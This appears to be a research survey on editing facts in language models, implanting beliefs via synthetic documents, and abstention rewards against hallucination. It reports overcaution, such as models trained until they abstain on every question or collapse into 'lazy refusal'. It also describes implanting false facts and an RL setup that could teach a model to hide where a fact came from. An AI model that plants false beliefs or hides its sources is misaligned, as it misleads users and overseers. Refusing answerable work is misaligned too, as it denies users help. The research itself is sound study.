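Changing one fact usually makes others outdated. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, named these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test whether edited models handle them. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

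| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Changes to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Changes to include Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Changes to include Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
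| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Changes to include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Stays the same: Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Stays the same |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. The failures therefore come from the editing, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. The weight-editing methods still averaged only 38% to 66% on these questions, depending on the model and the set of edits.

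Scores on the alias test were about 87% or higher in every setting, but the other tests were much harder. On GPT-2, ROME scored 27% on logical generalisation and about 38% on relation specificity and on each of the compositionality tests. On GPT-J, its logical generalisation score was 54% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

The researchers also sorted 200 failures for each of several models. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of the failures were the old answer, 45% were replies such as "unknown", and 34.5% were a different wrong answer or unrelated text. For GPT-2, the shares were 27%, 31% and 42%. The old answer was the least common failure in both models. The "unknown" replies are also a loss wherever the answer should have stayed the same, because the model could answer correctly before the edit.

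Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They put the new fact at the start of the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the model's weights. With LLaMA, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. But a program has to insert the sentence every time, because the old belief is still in the model.

### Which facts an edit reaches

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed an explanation based on gradients. A fact's gradient lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of its answer. If an edit moves the weights along the gradient of fact x, the probability of fact y's answer changes in proportion to the overlap between the two gradients. The researchers measure this by

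GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

This is close to the similarity term in Ren's account of how training on one text affects another.

Qin and colleagues report that direct edits typically succeed more than 90% of the time, while success on related facts rarely exceeds 50%. They say this is true even for the simplest RippleEdits task, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores for aliases in the original study. Across models and methods, related facts were more likely to update when GradSim was high, with correlations of up to 0.85. This is evidence that an edit spreads to other facts based on the weights they share with the edited fact, whether or not they follow from it.

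Suppose a developer changes DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The researchers describe three ways this goes wrong:

- The model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", contradicting the edit. The gradients of a statement and its negation are very similar, so raising the probability of one raises the other.
- Asked what language he speaks, it answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic". This is a new falsehood, and the gradient for "Syria" is closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" is.
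- An edit in one language mostly fails to appear in another. In tests with English and Chinese the gradients had almost nothing in common, so the old belief probably stayed in place.

These are correlations, and Qin and colleagues did not change the gradients to see whether the ripple effects changed too. GradSim was also not significantly related to the model's performance on facts that should stay the same, where a developer most needs a warning.

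Baser and colleagues offer a better predictor of unwanted changes, the similarity between the model's activations for two facts at the last of the layers that store facts. Computing it requires no gradients. To test it, they edited one fact in each of 1,000 pairs and measured how far the model's output on the other fact shifted. Across five editing methods and three models, the rank correlation between similarity and shift was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise correlations, and a shift doesn't always make an answer wrong. But a developer could use the measure to pick which facts to retest, including some with no obvious link to the edit, as in the paper's opening illustration, where updating a political fact alters the model's answer about music.

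### Correcting real hallucinations

RippleEdits uses many invented facts, whereas a developer wants to correct mistakes that the model actually makes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, built HalluEditBench from such mistakes, after confirming that the model answered each question wrongly. It contains more than 6,000 hallucinations on 26 topics, about 2,000 for each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

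Earlier test sets did not exclude questions the model could already answer correctly. Before editing, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three popular sets. Scores of 95% or more after editing therefore included many answers that had needed no correction.

HalluEditBench gives each method five scores:

- Efficacy is the share of the original questions that the model now answers correctly. It starts at 0%.
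- Generalisation covers other questions about the same fact, including rewordings, yes-or-no questions and reversed ones.
- Portability covers questions that take up to six steps of reasoning. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland.
- Locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions about the same subject that stay the same.
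- Robustness measures whether the model keeps the correction when a user disputes it for up to ten turns.

The table gives the main results. Most of the percentages are approximate.

| Method | How it edits | Results |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Fine-tunes the model on the new fact | Efficacy about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral; locality about 80% on Mistral |
| ROME and MEMIT | Change selected weights | Efficacy above FT-M's; locality below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral; corrections on those two models survive repeated challenges |
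| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | Efficacy above ROME's; locality below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral; weak under challenge |
| GRACE | Looks up corrections in a separate memory | Highest efficacy; generalisation worse than before editing; weak under challenge |
| ICE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | Second-highest efficacy; the only clear gain in generalisation; locality about 60% on Llama 3; weak under challenge |

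Every method except ICE usually lowered the models' portability scores. Some answers that had been right therefore became wrong, and the models apparently did not reason from the corrected fact. The locality scores are harder to interpret. A score of 40% means that 60% of the answers changed, but the test didn't require the original answers to be right, so some of the changes may have replaced one falsehood with another.

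### How testers gave away the answer

The usual way of testing edits also inflated the scores. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, traced much of the problem to teacher forcing. In this method, the testing program gives the model the question and the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one, regardless of what the model would have written itself (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026).

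For example, one question is whom the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. If each name is one token, teacher forcing means giving the model the question followed by "Horacio" and checking whether it predicts "Coppola". A model that would have begun with another man's name can still predict "Coppola", and the usual test then gives it half marks. The test also cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer, so it misses anything false that comes afterwards.

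Yang and colleagues removed these aids. They let the models write freely until they stopped, put instructions before each question as a real product would, and used another language model to mark the replies. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B on questions it originally got wrong. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, and WISE adds a memory.

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question |
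|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

The average on the original wording was 38.5%. GRACE had the highest efficacy on HalluEditBench but came last here, so changing how methods are tested can reverse their ranking. This is partly because GRACE depends heavily on the exact prompt. On Llama 3 8B, adding instructions before the question cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. Models edited with GRACE or WISE also tended to give the correct answer and then add false statements in the same reply.

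Developers usually have more than one mistake to correct. When Yang and colleagues applied edits one after another to the same model, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 edits. A method that can correct one birthday may therefore be useless for correcting a long list of reported errors.

### Ripple effects in 2026

Newer methods have improved on these results, but an edit is still not safe without retesting. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five weight-editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit updated 67% of the facts that should have changed but damaged 71% of those that should not have, despite its protection for preserved keys.

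Their own method, JNO, chooses new values together for the edited fact and all the related facts that should change. It penalises large changes at keys that resemble the key of a fact that should stay the same. If the chosen values would not produce the intended answers, JNO does not make the edit.

After being edited with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B answered the direct question correctly 99.2% of the time, but it scored 60.5% on logical generalisation and 55.7% on relation specificity, which tests for unwanted changes. Huang, Liu and colleagues raised these two scores to 72.1% and 72.4% with JNO, though the model still failed more than a quarter of the tests for unwanted changes. Its score on the direct question was lower, at 96.2%, because JNO refused 3.7% of the edits.

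Every method in that comparison also received a list of related facts to update or preserve. This makes the remaining errors more worrying, because a developer can't list everything that depends on a fact. For instance, a developer who edits someone's date of birth might not know that the model has also learned that this person shares a birthday with someone famous. The largest model in the comparison had 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not carry over to current commercial models.

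### Training on documents

A model can repeat a correction without using it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured "belief depth" in *Believe It or Not*. They tested whether a model uses the fact in related tasks and reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents other things it treats as true.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model used this claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the claim, they told the model that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

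Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit, persuasive prompts and synthetic document finetuning. Synthetic document finetuning starts with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then writes articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The developer trains the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

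AlphaEdit often implanted one part or consequence of a claim without the rest, leaving the model with contradictory beliefs. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, so the old belief was still there. Models trained on documents used most claims in related tasks and defended them in debate. Asking a document-trained Qwen3 32B to reason longer made little difference.

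The documents probably worked better because they supplied the connections that a single-sentence edit leaves out. A model trained on recipes, safety manuals and equipment guides that mention baking temperatures learns both the claim and what follows from it. Slocum and colleagues also tried training on paraphrases of the description, and found that variety was a main reason the documents worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break each detailed story into single sentences to use it.

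Training on documents worked least well for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used it to solve physics problems, but called the claim false when asked to find errors in a text. A true correction should conflict with fewer other facts, although a lot of training text may support a popular myth.

Evidence from the model's internal activations is mixed. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true, but they also did so for claims that were only stated in a prompt, which the model readily abandoned. Stricter probes picked out most of the false claims that document training had implanted in Llama 3.1 8B, except the most plausible ones. These probes may have detected the style of the synthetic documents rather than the model's disbelief.

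A claim may pass the behavioural tests without replacing an older association. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that synthetic documents could create new associations that shaped what a model learned later, but did not reliably override an existing one.

### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

Document training can also change beliefs that the documents never mention. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes an experiment that implanted three false claims in Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A probe scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true) before and after training. For each claim, the statements included the claim itself, 20 others that it made more likely, and the negations of those 20.

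When the false claim was a set of cake-baking instructions, its score in the smaller model rose by 0.53 and the scores of related statements rose by 0.27. In the larger model, the claim's score rose by 0.38, but the scores of related statements fell by 0.02. Contradictions arise when a model adopts a claim without changing its related beliefs, as the larger model apparently did here. It did connect a different claim, that the results of calculations depend on where you are, with related statements.

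The experiment also tested 40 simple true and false statements, such as whether the Great Wall of China is in China. In the larger model, the gap between the average scores for true and false statements was 0.88 before training. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims, mainly because true statements scored lower. Training on booking dialogues or helpful conversations barely changed it.

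But training on mathematics problems also reduced the gap, to 0.75, so false content may not be the only cause. The probe is also an imperfect measure of belief. It scored the discovery of a made-up dwarf planet at 0.85 before the model had read anything about it. The experiment is therefore a reason to check for damage, but it doesn't show that the model would state more falsehoods.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*. They asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real or fictional, and compared the probability the models gave to "real" for each group. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a non-existent river. A developer who trains a model on documents to correct one falsehood might therefore make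 it more willing to accept others, although Sutradhar and Roger implanted false facts and did not test true corrections.

To avoid a separate training run for each fact, they also trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many facts. Each document began with its fact in a tag, so that the model would learn to treat whatever was in the tag as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new facts without mentioning the tag 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9% before training. It remained better at telling what is real than the models trained on a single fact, but backed down more easily when a user disagreed.

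The researchers added reinforcement learning that penalised any mention of the tag, even in the model's reasoning. They warn that this could teach the model to hide where it got a fact without making it believe the fact any more deeply. They propose the method for research, not for products.

None of this training measurably changed the models' scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A developer who runs only such tests after writing in a fact would miss the damage to the model's ability to distinguish what is real from what is not.

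## Rewarding "I don't know" across many questions

A developer can write a correct fact into a model only if they know it, and nobody knows the birthday of everyone a user might ask about. The developer can instead ask the model thousands of questions, penalise any wrong answer rather than target particular falsehoods, and score "I don't know" separately.

The model in the earlier example gives probabilities of 0.50 to wrong answer A, 0.30 to wrong answer B, and 0.10 each to the correct answer C and "I don't know". Training against A alone made B the usual reply. If a right answer instead scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the model's average score is −0.70. Reinforcement learning raises the logit of each reply that scores above this average and lowers the others, in proportion to the reply's probability and its score's distance from the average. With a step size of η, the average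 logit changes are −0.15η for A, −0.09η for B, +0.17η for C and +0.07η for "I don't know". Both falsehoods lose probability because B is now penalized as much as A. If the model never produced C, "I don't know" would be the only reply to score above average.

Enough training on this one question would simply teach the model to answer C. To learn when to abstain, it needs many questions.

### When answering is worth the risk

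Suppose a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% at λ = 3, 90% at λ = 9 and about 96% at λ = 25. With λ = 0, any guess is worth making. A model that guesses uniformly among 365 birthdays should give a date only if λ is below 1/364.

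A developer can get the same threshold by giving credit for abstaining instead. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, the model should answer when p > t. Setting t = λ/(1 + λ) is therefore equivalent to a penalty of λ. If wrong answers score −1 and abstentions score r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

A high threshold changes what "I don't know" means. With λ = 9, a model that is 80% sure of a date should abstain, although it has a good idea of the answer. A user who doesn't know the threshold would misjudge what the model believes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that scoring replies only as right, wrong or abstaining doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I would guess".

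### Why right-or-wrong scoring can't teach abstention

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, since at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 out of 10, lower than a fair answer containing factual errors, which could score 5 or 6.

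Training on right-or-wrong rewards has the same flaw, as Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, explain. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. The program then computes each answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. If a right answer earns +1 and any other reply earns −1, both replies earn −1 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If the abstention earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

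Under the three-valued reward, an abstention scores above its group's average only if the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards abstaining when its chance of being right is below 50%, without anyone telling it what that chance is.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over all four. "With documents" means a search program added relevant text to the prompt.

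| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents | Abstained, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

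Without documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. The right-or-wrong reward produced a more accurate model that never abstained and gave more wrong answers than before. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose that model. Qwen2.5 7B lost more accuracy under the three-valued reward, dropping from 22.7% to 18.6% without documents, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

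Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. On CRAG with documents, raising it from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 increased the Llama model's abstention rate from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7% and lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. A score of 0, which gives the 50% threshold, was a good compromise here, but a medical product might justify 0.5.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

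A single penalty can't suit every use, because an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each test question states how the grader will score the answer. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the question tells the model to make its best guess. They want developers to add such rules to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main ones still reward guessing.

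They tested the idea on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the method returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". The table shows each model's average score without and with this method.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
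|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would leave it out. Under open rubrics, it raised every score. The gains in the middle column in effect come from a different method, because when wrong answers carried no penalty, the program picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

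Much of the improvement comes from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating it, the method still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule also lets a cautious model guess when wrong answers carry no penalty. In another run, GPT-5-mini scored 16.0% on ordinary accuracy and o4-mini scored 20.6%. When told to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

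With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the table scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by abstaining on everything. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. Real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A good result under open rubrics therefore shows that a model can adjust to a stated penalty, but not whether it can judge for itself how serious a mistake would be.

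### Stating a penalty and training with one

Older models responded even less to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with either no stated penalty or a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer. On 1,273 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, the models never chose the fifth option, "I don't know", though their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a 25-point penalty, a model that answers everything and is wrong 6% of the time scores an average of 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56, so it would do better never to answer.

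In one transcript, a question about two salaries left out one of the pay rises. DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity and the five-point penalty, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then answered 99,076.92, which was wrong.

The penalty had some effect on harder questions. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rose from 4.9% with no penalty to 20.8% at λ = 100. But at that penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident, and no model got more than about 74% of these questions right, so GPT-4o was still answering far too often.

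Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of a model for each value of λ. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems and for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions.

| λ | Threshold | Maths: wrong | Maths: abstained | Maths: right when answering | Medicine: abstained | Medicine: right when answering |
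|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 46.2% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 78.9% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | Nearly all | – |

In mathematics, λ = 1 cut wrong answers by almost half and lowered accuracy by less than one point, from 88.5% to 87.6%. Caution lowered accuracy far more in medicine, where the small model got only half the questions right to begin with. At λ = 5, it answered 0.9% of the medical questions incorrectly but only 6.3% correctly. At λ = 10, it abstained on almost everything, as it should if its confidence never reaches the 91% threshold.

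The effect came from training, because stating a penalty barely affected the medical model on its own. Before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 slightly lowered the model's abstention rate, from 6.6% to 5.9%, when it should have raised it.

Keeping a separate copy for each penalty is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one mathematics model on all the penalties, stating the current one in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by 8 points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 for the separate copies. It behaved much like a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. Open rubrics require a model to adjust how often it abstains to the stated penalty, and this result suggests that such adjustment is hard to train, at least in a model of this size.

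Another option is to train the model to state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold. If the model states a confidence of q and is right with probability p, a common calibration reward averages 2pq − q², plus a term that q doesn't affect. The average is highest at q = p, when the model states its true chance of being right. In mathematics at λ = 1, this approach nearly matched Reinforced Hesitation, answering 87.3% of problems correctly and 7.4% incorrectly. At λ = 10, it answered only 42.7% correctly, compared with 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation, at a similar error rate. With stated confidence, though, a developer can change the threshold without retraining, and users can see how sure the model is.

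A program can also use abstentions to decide when to ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to the most cautious copy first and passed it to the next one whenever a copy abstained. When the chain ended at the λ = 1 copy, it got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.53 calls per problem. The λ = 1 copy alone did almost as well with one call, so there is a stronger case for a chain that ends with a person or a search engine.

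### The hallucination tax

Developers often train models on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward to improve their reasoning. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that this training could reduce abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80%, an effect they call a hallucination tax.

Researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unanswerable by removing or blurring information. In one original problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The altered version omits the starting number, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

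Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which they rewarded only "I don't know". The table shows how often each model abstained on two sets of unanswerable questions that people had written or labelled.

| Model | Maths: ordinary training | Maths: with 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary training | Factual: with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
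| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The change more than undid the damage in the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on only 30% of the unanswerable mathematics questions before this training. The smallest model needed a training mix with 30% unanswerable problems. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few points, though it fell by ten on one set of 40 competition problems.

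Unlike the three-valued reward, the reward in this experiment gave "I don't know" nothing on an answerable problem, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that couldn't solve the problem still had reason to guess. Like the detector built on the Commit-Abstain Circuit, the model learned to notice when a question has no answer. That doesn't cover questions about people's birthdays, which have answers the model may not know.

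### Abstaining too much

A model rewarded for abstaining may learn to abstain on everything. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical questions, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward for abstaining. With an abstention reward of 0, Qwen3-4B abstained on 16% of the test questions and Granite 3.3 2B on 78%. With a reward of 0.3, Granite abstained on every test question.

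Under the threshold rule, Granite was partly right to be cautious. An abstention reward of 0 sets the threshold at 50%, and Granite had answered only about 45% of the questions correctly before training. A reward that works for one model can therefore make a weaker one stop answering. The percentages are rough because the test set had only about 100 questions.

On open-ended mathematics, the opposite failure occurred. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training it never abstained. To address this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

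A weak start can harm search agents even more. These are models that query a search engine several times before answering. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. In principle, the model should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Instead, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right. The researchers blame a bias towards "lazy refusal", which arises because giving up takes one short reply, while a right answer takes several successful steps that an untrained agent has not yet learned.

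Their remedy adjusts the reward to each question. They first estimate p, the chance that a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, and raise any estimate below 0.05 to 0.05. The basic reward for abstaining is then

r = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question with p = 0.05 but only 0.13 on one with p = 0.5. If the estimate is accurate, answering pays whenever p is above about 0.25. The program also lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the model abstains less often.

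Zhang and colleagues used this method on an agent that had first learned to search from another model's examples. The share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 raised that share to a similar 64.9% but cut accuracy over all questions to 48.8%. The adjusted reward also prevented the collapse in the agent that had no such examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could make models abstain more on minority cultures and less common languages, which they tend to know less about.

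*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) limits needless abstention more directly. On answerable questions, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On unanswerable questions, "I don't know" earns 0.3, and the model earns another 0.7 if it correctly explains what is missing. For example, if a question asks for x² + y without defining y, the model must say that y is undefined to earn the 0.7. Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model became better at abstaining and at explaining what was missing, while still performing well on answerable questions.

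This reward is a poor way to stop a model from inventing birthdays, because each birthday question is answerable, so even a hopeless guess scores higher than admitting ignorance. The reward suits questions that leave out necessary information, where explaining what is missing helps the user more than a bare "I don't know".

### How training on unfamiliar questions shapes errors

Some of a model's finetuning examples contain facts it did not learn in pretraining. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the answers in these examples strongly influence what the model says about other things it doesn't know.

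Researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. For questions about unfamiliar material, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the first version's training data, and were always B or C in the second's. Both models favoured the right letter on new questions about familiar material. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers spread evenly over all four letters, while the second model's moved towards an even split between B and C.

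Kang and colleagues explain this as a blind guess. When the model can't connect a question to its answer, it can still reduce its training penalty by learning the distribution of answers to unfamiliar questions. It then uses that distribution to answer new unfamiliar questions.

The same thing happened with open trivia questions. The researchers measured familiarity by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. They then compared three sets of training labels:

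- With the true answer to every question, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions only, it abstained more as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels placed at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Even true corrections can therefore encourage false answers to other questions. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the real birthdays of a thousand obscure people. The model may learn few of the dates, but it can learn to answer such questions with a date, and then invent one for someone who wasn't in the training set.

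Reinforcement learning followed the same pattern. When a right answer scored +2 and anything else scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead of −3, so that answering raised the expected score only if the answer was more than 60% likely to be right, the model abstained on them.

The effect also occurs in reward models, which developers train to score answers when they have no list of correct ones. If all the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were true statements, it rated other unfamiliar statements as true. A developer who uses such a model may reward the made-up claims they want to stop. Kang and colleagues recommend training the reward model to give low scores when it lacks the relevant knowledge, because overrating a false statement does more harm than underrating a true one.

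### Does learned abstention track knowledge?

A model may abstain because it lacks the answer, or because the question resembles ones where it learned to say "I don't know". The best way to tell whether it had the answer is to check whether it would have been correct if it had given one.

In Kalai and colleagues' run on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions and answered 43% of the rest correctly. When instructed in the question to make a best guess, it abstained on only 1.5%, but the share of all questions it got right rose by just 5.8 points. Only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

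Mohamadi and colleagues made a similar check with the copy that had no penalty for errors. It solved 34% of the mathematics problems on which the λ = 1 copy usually abstained, and 92% of the rest. In medicine, the figures were 38% and 62%. The abstentions therefore matched the model's limits less closely when it had to recall facts than when it had to solve problems, although the medical model was also smaller.

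The medical models had trained on short questions, with a median of about ten words, and Mohamadi and colleagues also tested them on descriptions of patients with a median of 114 words. The penalty-free copy got 50.1% of the short questions and 52.5% of the long ones right, but the λ = 1 copy abstained on 46% of the short questions and only 24% of the long ones. Something about the form of the question affected how often it abstained. Its abstentions still partly reflected a lack of knowledge, because the penalty-free copy was right on only 36% of the long questions on which the λ = 1 copy usually abstained.

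The models' stated reasons for abstaining also suggest that they use a mixture of cues. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles and found that the model cited effort in 59% of them, with remarks such as "This is taking too long". It described a contradiction or other dead end in the reasoning in only 14%. Effort is a reasonable cue for puzzles, especially since the prompt told the model to abstain if it couldn't finish within a length limit. It is less useful for birthdays, because a model can invent a date in a few tokens.

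Wei and colleagues tested their factual-question model on school mathematics, which its training had not covered. It abstained on only 2.7% of the problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the 83.0% it had solved before training. They compared it with R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to every training question it failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. The R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. It had apparently learned to abstain on anything that looked unusual. Fine-tuning may also have damaged its ability to do mathematics, because a model fine-tuned only on correct factual answers solved just 16.3%.

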